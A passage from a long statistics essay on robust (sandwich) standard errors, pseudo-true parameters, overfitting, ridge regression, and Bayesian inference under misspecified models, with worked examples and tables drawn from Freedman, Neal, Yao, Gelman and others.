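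Buja and colleagues compared the usual and sandwich standard errors in a regression from earlier research on homelessness, which covered 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial property, the usual standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich standard error was 0.59, so the ratio of estimate to standard error dropped from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the usual one, at 0.11 compared with 0.19.

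The sandwich variance estimator relies on a large-sample approximation, so it can be unreliable when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In regression, the estimator uses squared residuals, which overfitting shrinks, so without a correction it tends to underestimate the variance in small samples. The economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend that researchers routinely adjust for this.

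### Freedman's objection

The sandwich corrects the standard error but does not change the estimate. The statistician David Freedman thought this was of little use. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) argues that if the model is nearly right, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may get the variance right, but for a parameter that probably means nothing, except perhaps as a description of the data. Breheny quotes Freedman as seeing no clear reason for practitioners to want "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". White's abstract had already acknowledged that the estimator's limit may or may not be the quantity of interest.

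The dilemma leaves out models that are right about averages but badly wrong about the spread around them, as when the noise is larger at some inputs than at others. The estimate then converges to the right value, and only its standard error needs correcting. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to estimate the parameters of the average correctly, and the normal and Poisson likelihoods are among those that meet it. But this reply doesn't help with the case that concerned Freedman most, outcomes that are either 0 or 1, because their average determines the whole distribution. If the observations are independent and the model has the averages right, it has everything right, so the standard error doesn't need the sandwich correction.

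Another reply is to accept that the model is wrong and reinterpret what it estimates. Buja and colleagues treat the slope as part of the best linear summary of a population, which exists whether or not the true relationship is linear. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio cite a more specific reading, in which the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the true curve's slopes along the range of $x$. For the parabola on $[0,1]$, the slope at $x$ is $2x$, the weight is $6x(1-x)$, and the average is 1. If an experimenter assigned $x$ at random, this is an average causal effect. I think this answers the objection that the slope is meaningless for linear regression, but it helps only readers who want that particular average, and the weights depend on where the inputs fall.

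King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, found that 66% of the regression articles in the *American Political Science Review* between 2009 and 2012 reported robust standard errors. They instead see a gap between robust and classical standard errors as a warning that the model needs rebuilding. A regression of vote share can estimate a coefficient correctly and still give the wrong probability that the Democrat wins, because that probability depends on the whole distribution of vote share. Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), likewise preferred to model unequal variances directly.

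Rebuilding the model often means adding terms, and each new coefficient adds estimation error. Buja and colleagues point out that if the analyst picks the new terms by looking at the data, the standard errors of the final model are also invalid.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask whether a sensible decision-maker would act on the closest member anyway, a target that econometricians call "pseudo-true". They remove sampling error by supposing that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. The model imposes $k$ conditions on $p$ unknowns, with $k > p$. If the model is wrong, usually no values of the unknowns satisfy every condition, so the estimator minimises a weighted sum of squared violations of the conditions. The minimum, $J_W$, is a lower bound on how wrong the model is, but the data give no upper bound. Treating the minimising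 values as the truth therefore assumes that the model is no more wrong than this lower bound.

They find that a Bayesian would do this only under special priors, which make large errors in the model extremely unlikely. Mixing in even a tiny probability of a fixed, spread-out alternative destroys the result whenever $J_W > 0$. In its place they offer an interval that stays wide however much data there is. For a single unknown it runs

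$$\theta_W \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\frac{J_W}{k-1}}\;\sigma_W,$$

where $\theta_W$ is the minimising value, $t_{k-1}$ is a critical value of Student's $t$ distribution, and $\sigma_W$ grows as the sum of squared misses becomes flatter around its minimum.

Suppose four enormous studies meant to measure the same effect give estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With equal weights, the closest value is 3 and $J_W$ is 14. A sandwich interval would shrink almost to the point 3 because the studies have very little sampling error. The new interval runs from about −0.4 to 6.4. Its 95% coverage is an average over priors that treat weighted errors in every direction as equally likely. An analyst who suspects a flaw that pushes all four studies the same way doesn't hold such a prior, so they shouldn't rely on the interval.

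This supports Freedman's objection when the goal is to estimate the parameter itself, such as the effect of a drug or a tax. The objection is weaker for prediction, because the closest member of the model has the best expected log score of any member on new data from the same source. It becomes stronger again if the source changes. For example, the line that best fits the parabola on $[0,1]$ predicts 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4.

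### Overfitting makes the plug-in prediction overconfident

Now suppose the model contains the truth, so misfit is zero, and we fit the five coefficients of a quartic to twelve points. On average, $5\sigma^2$ of the noise's squared length lies along the model's five dimensions and moves the fitted curve, and the remaining $7\sigma^2$ ends up in the residuals.

Maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance as the average squared residual, so

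$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{7}{12}\sigma^2, \qquad \text{while the real squared error on new readings is}\qquad \Big(1+\frac{5}{12}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

The real error is 2.4 times what the fitted model implies. The noise absorbed along the five dimensions pulls the curve away from the truth and is missing from the residuals, so the plug-in prediction is both in the wrong place and too narrow.

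If the noise is Gaussian, then at an input where the curve's error is about average, a nominal 95% plug-in interval contains a new reading about 75% of the time for the quartic fitted to twelve points. The rate is 90% for the constant fitted to twelve points and 94% for the quartic fitted to 120.

Frequentists can partly correct the plug-in interval by dividing the sum of squared residuals by 7 instead of 12, which makes the variance estimate correct on average. Coverage rises only to about 86%, because the interval still ignores the error in the curve. An exact correction replaces the normal distribution with a Student's $t$ distribution and adds the curve's error to the width. The resulting interval is about 1.9 times as wide as the plug-in interval and has 95% coverage if the model is right. However, this is no longer a plug-in prediction. A $t$ distribution isn't a member of a Gaussian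 model, so the added uncertainty comes from outside the model.

Misfit raises the noise estimate, because left-out signal ends up in the residuals, while overfitting lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose an analyst fits three coefficients to twelve points, and the model leaves out a signal with mean square $\sigma^2/4$. The estimated noise variance averages $9/12 + 3/12 = 1$ times the true value, but the expected squared error on new observations at the same points is $1 + 3/12 + 3/12 = 1.5$ times $\sigma^2$.

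### When several members fit equally well

Betancourt warns that an estimator may also be unable to select a single member of the model. Some ties between members are harmless. In a mixture of two groups, for example, swapping the labels "group 1" and "group 2" changes the parameters but not the distribution, so every prediction stays the same.

Other ties matter when conditions change. Suppose two sensors gave identical readings throughout the data, and the outcome was always about twice the reading. Every pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 fits equally well, including $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(100,-98)$. If one day the first sensor reads 1 and the second 0.9, those three pairs predict 2, 1.8 and 11.8. The data give no reason to prefer one of them, so a program that returns a single pair must use some other rule to select it. A model with more coefficients than data points always has ties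 like this.

Estimates can also be imprecise when the sensors' readings are almost perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate is unique, but each coefficient has about 50 times the variance it would have if the readings were uncorrelated.

Misfit can produce a tie that more data won't break. In the example of the car at a fork, suppose the correct steering directions are −3 and +3, equally often, and the model is a single peak with a fixed width and heavy tails (a Cauchy distribution with scale 1). Two versions of this model are equally close to the true distribution, one centred at about −2.83 and the other at about +2.83. Maximum likelihood picks the side that happens to have more cases in the sample, so each side is equally likely to be chosen at any sample size. The fitted model then gives the correct direction on the other side a density 34 times lower than the one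 on the chosen side.

### Ridge regression

One way to break ties in the coefficients, and to calm near-ties, is the penalty on squared coefficients mentioned earlier. The method is called *ridge regression*, and it minimises

$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \hat\beta_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the columns of inputs and $I$ is now the identity matrix. For any $\lambda > 0$ the matrix in brackets has an inverse, even if two columns coincide, so the answer is unique. With the two identical sensors and a tiny $\lambda$, the answer is close to $(1,1)$, because that is the shortest of the tied solutions. The penalty prefers the equal split, and the data have no say in it.

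The penalty also trades bias for variance, and the trade is easiest to see when the columns are at right angles and each has a mean square of one. Ridge then multiplies every least-squares coefficient by the same factor, $s = n/(n+\lambda)$. The expected squared error of a coefficient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\beta_j - \beta_j)^2\big] = \underbrace{(1-s)^2\beta_j^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{s^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

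Least squares is the case $s = 1$, with no bias. Reduce $s$ slightly, and the variance falls in proportion to the reduction while the squared bias grows only with its square. A small enough penalty therefore always helps on average. The best factor for a single coefficient is

$$s = \frac{\beta_j^2}{\beta_j^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Dropping the term altogether ($s=0$) costs $\beta_j^2$, keeping it unpenalised costs $\sigma^2/n$, and the best factor costs less than either.

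The quartic with contributions 1.0, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02 shows the size of the gain. The excess errors below are for twelve points, noise variance 1 and no penalty on the constant.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.367 | 0.376 |
| 2.9 | 0.052 | 0.300 | **0.352** |
| 12 | 0.345 | 0.167 | 0.512 |

The best single penalty removes about a sixth of the error. It still does slightly worse than the plain quadratic fit, at 0.330, because it shrinks the strong linear term by the same factor as the nearly useless quartic one. In practice, an analyst can't read the best $\lambda$ off the table, since it depends on the true coefficients and the noise. With 120 points, a penalty of 2.9 makes almost no difference (0.041 against 0.042).

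Gelman called unbiased estimation, which has a strong following in applied economics, "a snare and a delusion" in the post *Some things I respect* (2013). The table supports him for prediction, though too large a penalty is worse than none. Ridge does not reduce misfit, because it selects from the same set of curves as least squares. It also still predicts with a single curve. The ridge estimate is the peak of a Bayesian posterior whose prior centres the penalised coefficients on zero with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, and the plug-in prediction ignores the rest of the posterior.

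## Does Bayesian averaging prevent overfitting?

A full Bayesian analysis averages over the whole posterior instead of choosing one curve, as ridge regression does, and some statisticians conclude that it therefore can't overfit. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Bayesian model choice* state that fully Bayesian procedures can't suffer from overfitting "exactly, because parameters aren't fitted". An earlier version made the same claim without the word "exactly".

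If Bayesian averaging prevents overfitting, a Bayesian has little reason to hold back test data. Ma (2017) drew that conclusion in *Bayesian Learning and Overfitting*. Yao wrote the 2023 post partly to answer emails asking why Bayesian models need cross-validation, which scores predictions on data left out of the fit.

The reason given in the lecture notes is weak on its own, because a posterior depends on the data, including its noise, even if we don't call that fitting. Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had a better argument.

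### Neal's argument

In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis published as a book in 1996, Neal granted that limiting a model's size makes sense under maximum likelihood, but argued that fear of overfitting is "not a good reason to limit complexity in a Bayesian context". A Bayesian chooses a model and a prior, collects data, computes the posterior and predicts, and the sample size doesn't change the model at any step. If the model and prior are right for a thousand observations, they are right for ten, although a mistake in the prior may do more damage when data are scarce.

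Small models are also rarely believable. A neural network with three hidden units can only produce a sum of three S-shaped curves, and few real relationships look like that. Neal advises using a network large enough to approximate any plausible function and letting the posterior represent the uncertainty left by a small sample.

A short proof gives the exact sense in which this works. Suppose the true parameter value is a random draw from the prior, and both the data $y$ and the new observation $\tilde y$ come from that member of the model. Then the posterior predictive distribution $p(\tilde y \mid y)$ is the actual distribution of $\tilde y$ among all cases that produce the same data. For any rival prediction $q$ based on the same data,

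$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\tilde y \mid y) - \log q(\tilde y \mid y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y)\big)\big] \ge 0.$$

The rival could be a plug-in prediction, or a Bayesian prediction from a smaller model. Neither can have a better expected log score.

Suppose we fit a polynomial to twelve points with noise variance 1, and one term is orthogonal to the others and scaled to have a mean square of one. Its true coefficient comes from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 0.06. Dropping the term adds 0.06 to the average squared error and estimating it by least squares adds 0.083, so by the break-even rule it isn't worth including. Bayesian averaging instead uses the posterior mean, which multiplies the least-squares coefficient by 0.42 and adds only 0.035, so the term is worth including even though the sample is small.

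The guarantee holds on average over the prior. If the true coefficient happens to be zero, dropping the term adds no error, while the Bayesian estimate still adds 0.015. In the post *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem of overfitting* (2018), Andrew Gelman made the general point that Bayesian inference avoids overfitting by design when judged on average over the prior, but an analyst whose prior differs from the distribution of real cases still has to worry about it.

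In the 2022 talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal said that overfitting shouldn't be a problem "if the model and prior are set up correctly", and that a good model then has no bias-variance tradeoff. On the same slide, Neal still advised holding out some data. One network in the talk had 17,457 parameters and learned from 3,000 molecules to predict a biological response, and Neal kept another 751 molecules for validation.

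### Yao's counter-argument

Yao's post claims that Bayesian inference overfits for any model and prior, at every data point. The proof compares the prediction of an observation when it is included in the data with the prediction when it is left out. It assumes that the observations are independent given $\theta$.

1. With all the data, the predictive density at observation $y_i$ is
$$p(y_i \mid y) = \int p_\theta(y_i)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta,$$
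which is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the densities $p_\theta(y_i)$, weighted by the posterior.
2. Including $y_i$ in the data multiplied the weight of each member by $p_\theta(y_i)$. To leave it out, divide the posterior by $p_\theta(y_i)$ and rescale so that the weights add up to one.
3. In the leave-one-out prediction, the density $p_\theta(y_i)$ then cancels in the numerator, leaving
$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\int \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i)}\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta},$$
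where $y_{-i}$ stands for the data without $y_i$. This is the harmonic mean of the same densities with the same weights.
4. A harmonic mean of positive numbers is smaller than their arithmetic mean unless the numbers are all equal. So the density at $y_i$ is higher when the analyst has already used $y_i$.

Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two members, whose densities at $y_i$ are 0.2 and 0.4. The arithmetic mean is 0.300 and the harmonic mean is $2/(5 + 2.5)$, or 0.267. Without $y_i$, the weights would have been two thirds on the first member and one third on the second. Including $y_i$ moved weight towards the member that fitted it better, which raised the averaged density at $y_i$ from 0.267 to 0.300.

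The LessWrong post *Are Bayesian methods guaranteed to overfit?* derives the result another way, and its argument gives the size of the difference:

$$p(y_i \mid y) - p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(p_\theta(y_i)\big)}{p(y_i \mid y_{-i})},$$

where the variance is over the posterior without $y_i$. In the example it is 0.0089, and dividing by 0.267 gives the difference of 0.033. The more the remaining members disagree about an observation, the more including it flatters the prediction.

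The formula also shows that the difference is zero when the variance is zero. Gelman pointed out these exceptions in replying to Yao. They occur when the model has no unknown parameters or when the observation gives no information about them. For instance, if $y_i$ is normal with mean $\theta x_i$ and variance 1, an observation at $x_i = 0$ has the same distribution whatever $\theta$ is. Yao had already excluded posteriors concentrated on a single point.

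Gelman objected that, on this definition, all fitting is overfitting, and a coin example shows why. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads is then 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after one head. Yao's inequality holds, since the observed head has probability 2/3 when it is included in the data and 1/2 when it is not. But if the coin really came from a collection with uniformly spread biases, the toss after a first head would land heads exactly 2/3 of the time, so an analyst who stayed at 1/2 to avoid a gap between the two probabilities would predict worse. The LessWrong post concludes that the definition is at fault, because some amount of fitting is ideal and overfitting should mean going beyond it.

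In the postscript, Yao limits the claim to a positive generalisation gap, which concedes most of what was in dispute. Yao also agrees that with a correct model the Bayesian prediction is optimal on average over the prior, and regards the misleading in-sample score as a problem for evaluating models.

Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) note in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that a fitted model generally predicts new data less accurately than the data it was fitted to, even if the model contains the true distribution and its parameters come from the specified prior. An analyst who compares several Bayesian models by their in-sample scores will therefore favour the ones that adapt most to the fitted data.

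While looking for ways to combine predictions from several models, Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023, *Locking and Quacking*) found that Bayesian regressions can overfit. They simulated 100 observations with a weak linear signal and fitted regressions with 1 to 100 inputs, giving the coefficients wide independent priors. The gap between the in-sample and leave-one-out log scores grew with the number of inputs.

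### What averaging repairs

Suppose we have a single reading $y$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. The plug-in prediction is a normal distribution centred on $y$ with variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is also centred on $y$ with variance 1, so averaging over it gives a predictive distribution centred on $y$ with variance 2.

If a normal prediction has variance $v$ and the outcome is a distance $d$ from its centre, its log score is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v) - d^2/(2v)$. For the reading already seen, $d$ is zero. For a new reading, $d$ is the difference between two independent errors, so $d^2$ averages 2.

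| Prediction | Score on the reading seen | Expected score on a new reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.92 | −1.92 | 1 |
| Posterior predictive | −1.27 | −1.77 | 0.5 |

Averaging halves the gap between the score on the old reading and the score on new readings, but about 70% of that reduction comes from a lower score on the old reading. The score on new readings improves by 0.15. Someone who knew the true mean would score −1.42 on new readings, and averaging reduces the shortfall from that score from 0.5 to 0.35.

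Yao also considered updates that raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ before combining it with the prior, and argued that the gap grows with $\alpha$. In this example the gap is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so ordinary Bayesian inference ($\alpha = 1$) has a gap of $1/2$, halfway between the gap of 0 from ignoring the data and the gap of 1 from maximum likelihood.

The halving disappears as the number of readings grows. For $n$ readings, Gelman and colleagues find a total gap of $n/(n+1)$ for the posterior predictive distribution, while the plug-in gap remains 1. With twelve readings the gaps are 0.92 and 1. In his reply to Yao, Gelman suggested that the factor of two is typical of well-behaved problems, but he scored random draws from the posterior on the old data and the posterior mean on new data. The squared errors are then $n$ and $n+1$ on average, compared with $n-1$ and $n+1$ for maximum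 likelihood, so the factor of two holds at every sample size. That factor doesn't describe the gap of the averaged prediction that a Bayesian would use.

A more informative prior narrows the gap further. If the prior carries as much information as $m$ readings, the gap is $n/(m+n+1)$, so a prior equivalent to twelve readings reduces it from 0.92 to 0.48. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. If a prior fixes the mean at the wrong value, the gap is zero, but the predictions are equally bad on old and new data.

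The quartic fitted to twelve points of flat data shows how averaging affects a larger model. If the analyst doesn't know the noise level and uses flat priors for the coefficients and for $\log\sigma$, the posterior predictive distribution is the same widened $t$ distribution that frequentists use for exact prediction intervals. For evenly spaced inputs, the KL divergence from the truth, per new reading at the same inputs, is as follows.

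| Model | Plug-in | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Quartic | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Averaging removes more than two thirds of the quartic's loss, because the wider $t$ distribution corrects the plug-in prediction's overconfidence. But under flat priors it doesn't move the centre of the prediction, because the posterior mean curve is the least-squares curve, with all its bends. That curve's average squared distance from the truth is still $5\sigma^2/12$. The averaged quartic remains nearly three times as far from the truth as the averaged constant.

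### Why a diffuse prior favours wild curves

The averaged quartic in Betancourt's twelve-point example also followed the noise because its prior was nearly flat. For evenly spaced inputs, that prior shrinks combinations of coefficients by at most about 3%, with the most shrinkage in the combination that the data constrain least.

Such a prior makes nearly flat curves very improbable, even though an analyst might choose it to avoid prejudging the answer. It treats values of each coefficient within a wide range as almost equally plausible. Each coefficient has a prior standard deviation of about 32 times that of the noise, so it has only a 2.5% chance of lying within one noise standard deviation of zero. The chance that all four coefficients $c_1$ to $c_4$ do so is about 1 in 2.5 million. Each further term with the same prior makes a nearly flat curve about 40 times less probable.

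Similarly, the variance of the curve's height between $x=-1$ and $x=1$, averaged over this prior, is 636 times the noise variance. If real cases looked like that, least squares would work very well, because the noise would hardly matter. Betancourt's data came from a flat line, which is among the least probable curves under the prior. The example doesn't contradict Neal's argument, because it doesn't meet the argument's condition that the prior be correct.

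Neal's large networks needed careful priors for this reason. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum over its hidden units. If each weight keeps the same prior spread as units are added, the spread of the output grows with the square root of their number, so a network with 10,000 units has ten times the spread of one with 100. Neal made the standard deviation of each weight inversely proportional to that square root. The prior over functions then converges to a limit as the network grows, so adding units doesn't make the functions vary more and more. Neal used priors of this kind to get the good results he reported for large networks on small data sets.

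Even in the limit of infinitely many units, an analyst still has to choose how rapidly the functions should vary. In his 2022 talk, Neal drew random functions from networks of 1,000 units and showed that raising the prior spread of the input weights from 1 to 5 makes the functions "wigglier". The right spread is usually unknown, so Neal gives it a prior covering a few orders of magnitude and infers it along with everything else. Whether this kind of prior preference can replace a limit on complexity also involves the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

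The Edinburgh notes describe a different way for a flexible prior to fail. Suppose a model builds its curve from a million narrow bumps spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst has twenty observations. Almost every bump is far from any observation, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior. Even if the true curve is smooth, the predictions between observations barely differ from those made before seeing the data. The notes attribute this to the narrowness of the bumps, and add that a model with many broad bumps and some regularisation would predict reasonably.

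Tightening the prior can also increase the error. The penalty of 12 in the earlier ridge example is equivalent to a prior variance of 1/12 for each term, and it raised the error from 0.417 to 0.512. If the truth were flat, the same prior would lower the error to 0.167. For a given truth, the trade-off remains, and the choice of prior determines whether the analyst errs toward misfit or overfitting.

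### Who is right about overfitting?

If overfitting means a positive generalisation gap, Yao is right that Bayesian models overfit, apart from degenerate cases. A Bayesian model's score on the data used to fit it is therefore not a sound basis for judging it. The gap is guaranteed to be positive at every point only in the leave-one-out comparison, because a new observation can score better than an old one by chance.

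If overfitting means that a complicated model predicts worse than a simpler one, Neal is right when the model and prior are correct, because the larger model then can't predict worse on average. This condition is demanding. The prior must match how often different truths occur, and an analyst can rarely check that from one data set. Betancourt's example shows how far off a casually chosen prior can be.

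Overfitting is defined here as noise moving predictions away from the true process, so some remains even when the prior is correct. In the example with prior variance 0.06, noise contributes 0.015 of the remaining error of 0.035. The other 0.020 comes from the shrinkage that limits the effect of noise. No other rule has lower average error over that prior, so shrinking further would add more error than it removed. The proof of this assumes that the model contains the true process. When it doesn't, a Bayesian predictor can keep overfitting no matter how much data it gets, as Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) prove in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*.

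## What does a Bayesian posterior do when the whole model is wrong?

The proof that Bayesian averaging predicts best assumes that the true process is a member of the model. Analysts rarely believe this of their own models, but they compute posteriors from them anyway. As data accumulate, the posterior usually narrows around the member closest to the true process, leaving the analyst nearly certain of a false distribution.

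### What can a prior mean when no member is true?

A prior probability of 10% on a member normally means a 10% chance that this member generated the data. If the analyst knows that none of the members did, all of these chances should be zero. In their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished the *M-closed* case, where the true process is one of the analyst's candidates but the analyst doesn't know which, from the *M-open* case, where it isn't among them.

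The usual reading of a prior works only in the M-closed case, where one of the models under consideration is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, quote the statistician Michael Goldstein on the case where none is: "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". Adding more wrong models doesn't help, because the analyst must then assign probabilities to several models while knowing that all are false.

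Bissiri and colleagues interpret the prior as the analyst's beliefs about which member of the model, $\theta^*$, is closest to the true process, whatever that process is. A prior probability of 10% on some range of $\theta$ then means a 10% chance that $\theta^*$ lies in that range. If the model contains the true process, $\theta^*$ is the true value and the prior has its usual meaning. The analyst can therefore use this interpretation without knowing whether the model contains the true process.

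A prior is harder to choose when the model is wrong, because the member of the model closest to the truth can depend on how the data were collected. For example, the slope of the line closest to a parabola changes with the range of the inputs, so a prior for that slope applies only to one particular range.

The new reading also removes the usual justification for Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of $\theta$ by $p_\theta(y)$, the probability of the data if $\theta$ is true. Knowing that $\theta$ is the *closest* member doesn't fix the probability of the data. Suppose the model contains all normal distributions with variance 1. The member with mean 0 is the closest one whether the true process is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 or variance 4, but an observation of 5 is nearly 6,000 times more probable in the second case.

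### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

Bissiri and colleagues offer a justification that doesn't treat any member as true. Take any probability distribution $q$ over the members as a candidate for the analyst's updated beliefs, and give it the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{poor fit to the data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}_{\text{distance from the prior}},$$

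where $\pi$ is the prior. Writing both terms as averages over $q$ and combining the logarithms gives

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p_\theta(y)\,\pi(\theta)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y)\big) - \log p(y).$$

The last term doesn't involve $q$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $q$ is the ordinary posterior. So Bayes' rule gives the exact minimum.

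For example, suppose two members have equal prior weight, and the data have density 0.1 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Keeping the weights equal gives a penalty of 1.75, and moving all the weight to the second member gives 1.90. Bayes' rule sets the weights to 1/4 and 3/4, which gives a penalty of 1.61.

The argument for this particular penalty is a consistency requirement. An analyst who updates on Monday's data, and then uses the result as the prior for Tuesday's, should end up with the same beliefs as one who analyses both days together. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within the broad class of divergences they consider, only the KL divergence meets this requirement. For the fit term, Jewson gives a separate reason to use the log score: it is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the density given to what happened. (A proper rule is one on which the true process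 gets the best expected score.)

Beliefs that are consistent between Monday and Tuesday can still be inaccurate. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria (2018)* requires users of this approach, like any other Bayesians, to be prepared to offer bets at the odds their posterior implies. When the model is misfit, they can lose badly on those bets.

### The posterior narrows, but to the wrong width

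If we divide the penalty by the number of observations $n$, then as $n$ grows the prior term shrinks towards zero, and the fit term approaches a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true process and the members, weighted by $q$. That average is smallest when $q$ puts all its weight on the member with the smallest divergence, so the posterior collapses onto the closest member.

Jewson credits Berk with an early proof in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too large for a finite list of parameters, on the condition that the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the closest member. (Without such conditions, concentration can fail.)

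*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) derives the posterior's shape for models with finitely many parameters. In a large sample, the log-likelihood near its peak $\hat\theta$ is approximately a parabola, $-\tfrac12 nI(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, where $I$ is again the curvature of the expected log score. The posterior is therefore approximately normal with variance $1/(nI)$. But the estimate $\hat\theta$ varies from sample to sample with the sandwich variance $J/(nI^2)$.

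If the model contains the true process, $J = I$ and the two variances agree, so a 95% credible interval (one that holds 95% of the posterior probability) contains the true value in about 95% of samples. Under misfit, it contains the closest member in a fraction

$$P\left(|Z| < 1.96\sqrt{I/J}\right)$$

of large samples, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The sample size has dropped out of this formula, so more data won't repair the coverage.

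White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show that a posterior can narrow as data are added even when the model has the wrong shape. They generated noisy data from a sine wave and fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 points. The posterior band for the line narrowed with each increase in the number of points.

### A worked example: the right mean and the wrong variance

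Suppose the model is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the true process is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 4. The closest member has the correct mean, $\theta^* = \mu$. Under a flat prior, the posterior after $n$ readings with average $\bar y$ is normal with mean $\bar y$ and variance $1/n$, so the 95% credible interval is $\bar y \pm 1.96/\sqrt n$.

The average of $n$ readings actually has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 true standard deviations on each side, so it contains $\mu$ in 67% of samples. An analyst who trusted the 95% probability and offered 19 to 1 on the interval would lose about a third of the bets, and each loss would cancel 19 wins.

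The posterior predictive distribution for a new reading is also too narrow. It is normal with mean $\bar y$ and variance $1 + 1/n$, but the difference between a new reading and $\bar y$ has variance $4(1 + 1/n)$. The actual variance is again 4 times the model's, so the 95% predictive interval also contains 67% of new readings at every sample size.

The expected KL divergence from the true process works out as

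$$\tfrac12(3 - \log 4) + \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\tfrac1n\right) \approx 0.81 + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

The model's average loss in log score per new reading, relative to the true process, is 0.85 with 12 readings and 0.81 with 120, and it stays at 0.81 with more. This means that, on average, the model gives each new reading less than half the density that the true process gives it.

The credible interval can also be too wide. If the true variance were 1/4, it would be twice as wide as it should be and would nearly always contain $\mu$. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models (2023)* states more generally that credible sets under misfit can be overconfident or too cautious, depending on the true process.

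When the true variance is 4 but the model assumes 1, the 95% credible interval for the mean and the 95% prediction interval each have only 67% coverage, and they need different repairs. Replacing the posterior variance $1/n$ with the sandwich variance $4/n$ doubles the width of the credible interval and restores its 95% coverage. This barely changes the prediction interval, because the model still assumes that readings have variance 1. Even an analyst who knew $\mu$ exactly would capture only 67% of new readings under that assumption.

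### Why an average can predict better than the best member

An average of a model's members usually isn't itself a member. If we average normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are normally distributed around $\mu$ with variance $s$, we get a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+s$. With $s = 3$, this is exactly the true process, which no single member can match.

| Variance $s$ of the means being averaged | Variance of the prediction | KL divergence from the true process |
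|---|---|---|
| 0 (closest member alone) | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1/12 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.19 |

The best average gives the means a variance of 3, but the ordinary posterior gives them a variance of only $1/n$. With twelve readings, that variance would lower the divergence from 0.81 to 0.69 if the posterior were centred exactly at $\mu$. The error in the centre adds 0.15, so the total is 0.85. As $n$ grows, both the error in the centre and the useful spread shrink to zero, and the prediction approaches that of the closest member alone.

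Averaging doesn't help against every kind of misfit. If the true variance is $v$, a small spread $s$ around the correct mean changes the divergence by about $(1-v)s/2$. The spread reduces the divergence if the data vary more than the model allows, and increases it if they vary less. If $v$ is 1/4, no average of the members predicts better than the closest one, because averaging can only widen the prediction.

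The earlier example of a car at a fork, where a peak on the left and a peak on the right are equally close to the truth, is a more extreme case. Suppose the sample contains 52 left turns and 48 right turns. Each of the four extra left turns multiplies the odds by 34, so the posterior odds for the left peak are more than a million to one. An even mixture of the two peaks has an average log score of −1.84 on new cases, compared with −2.94 for either peak alone.

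### Scoring the average instead of the members

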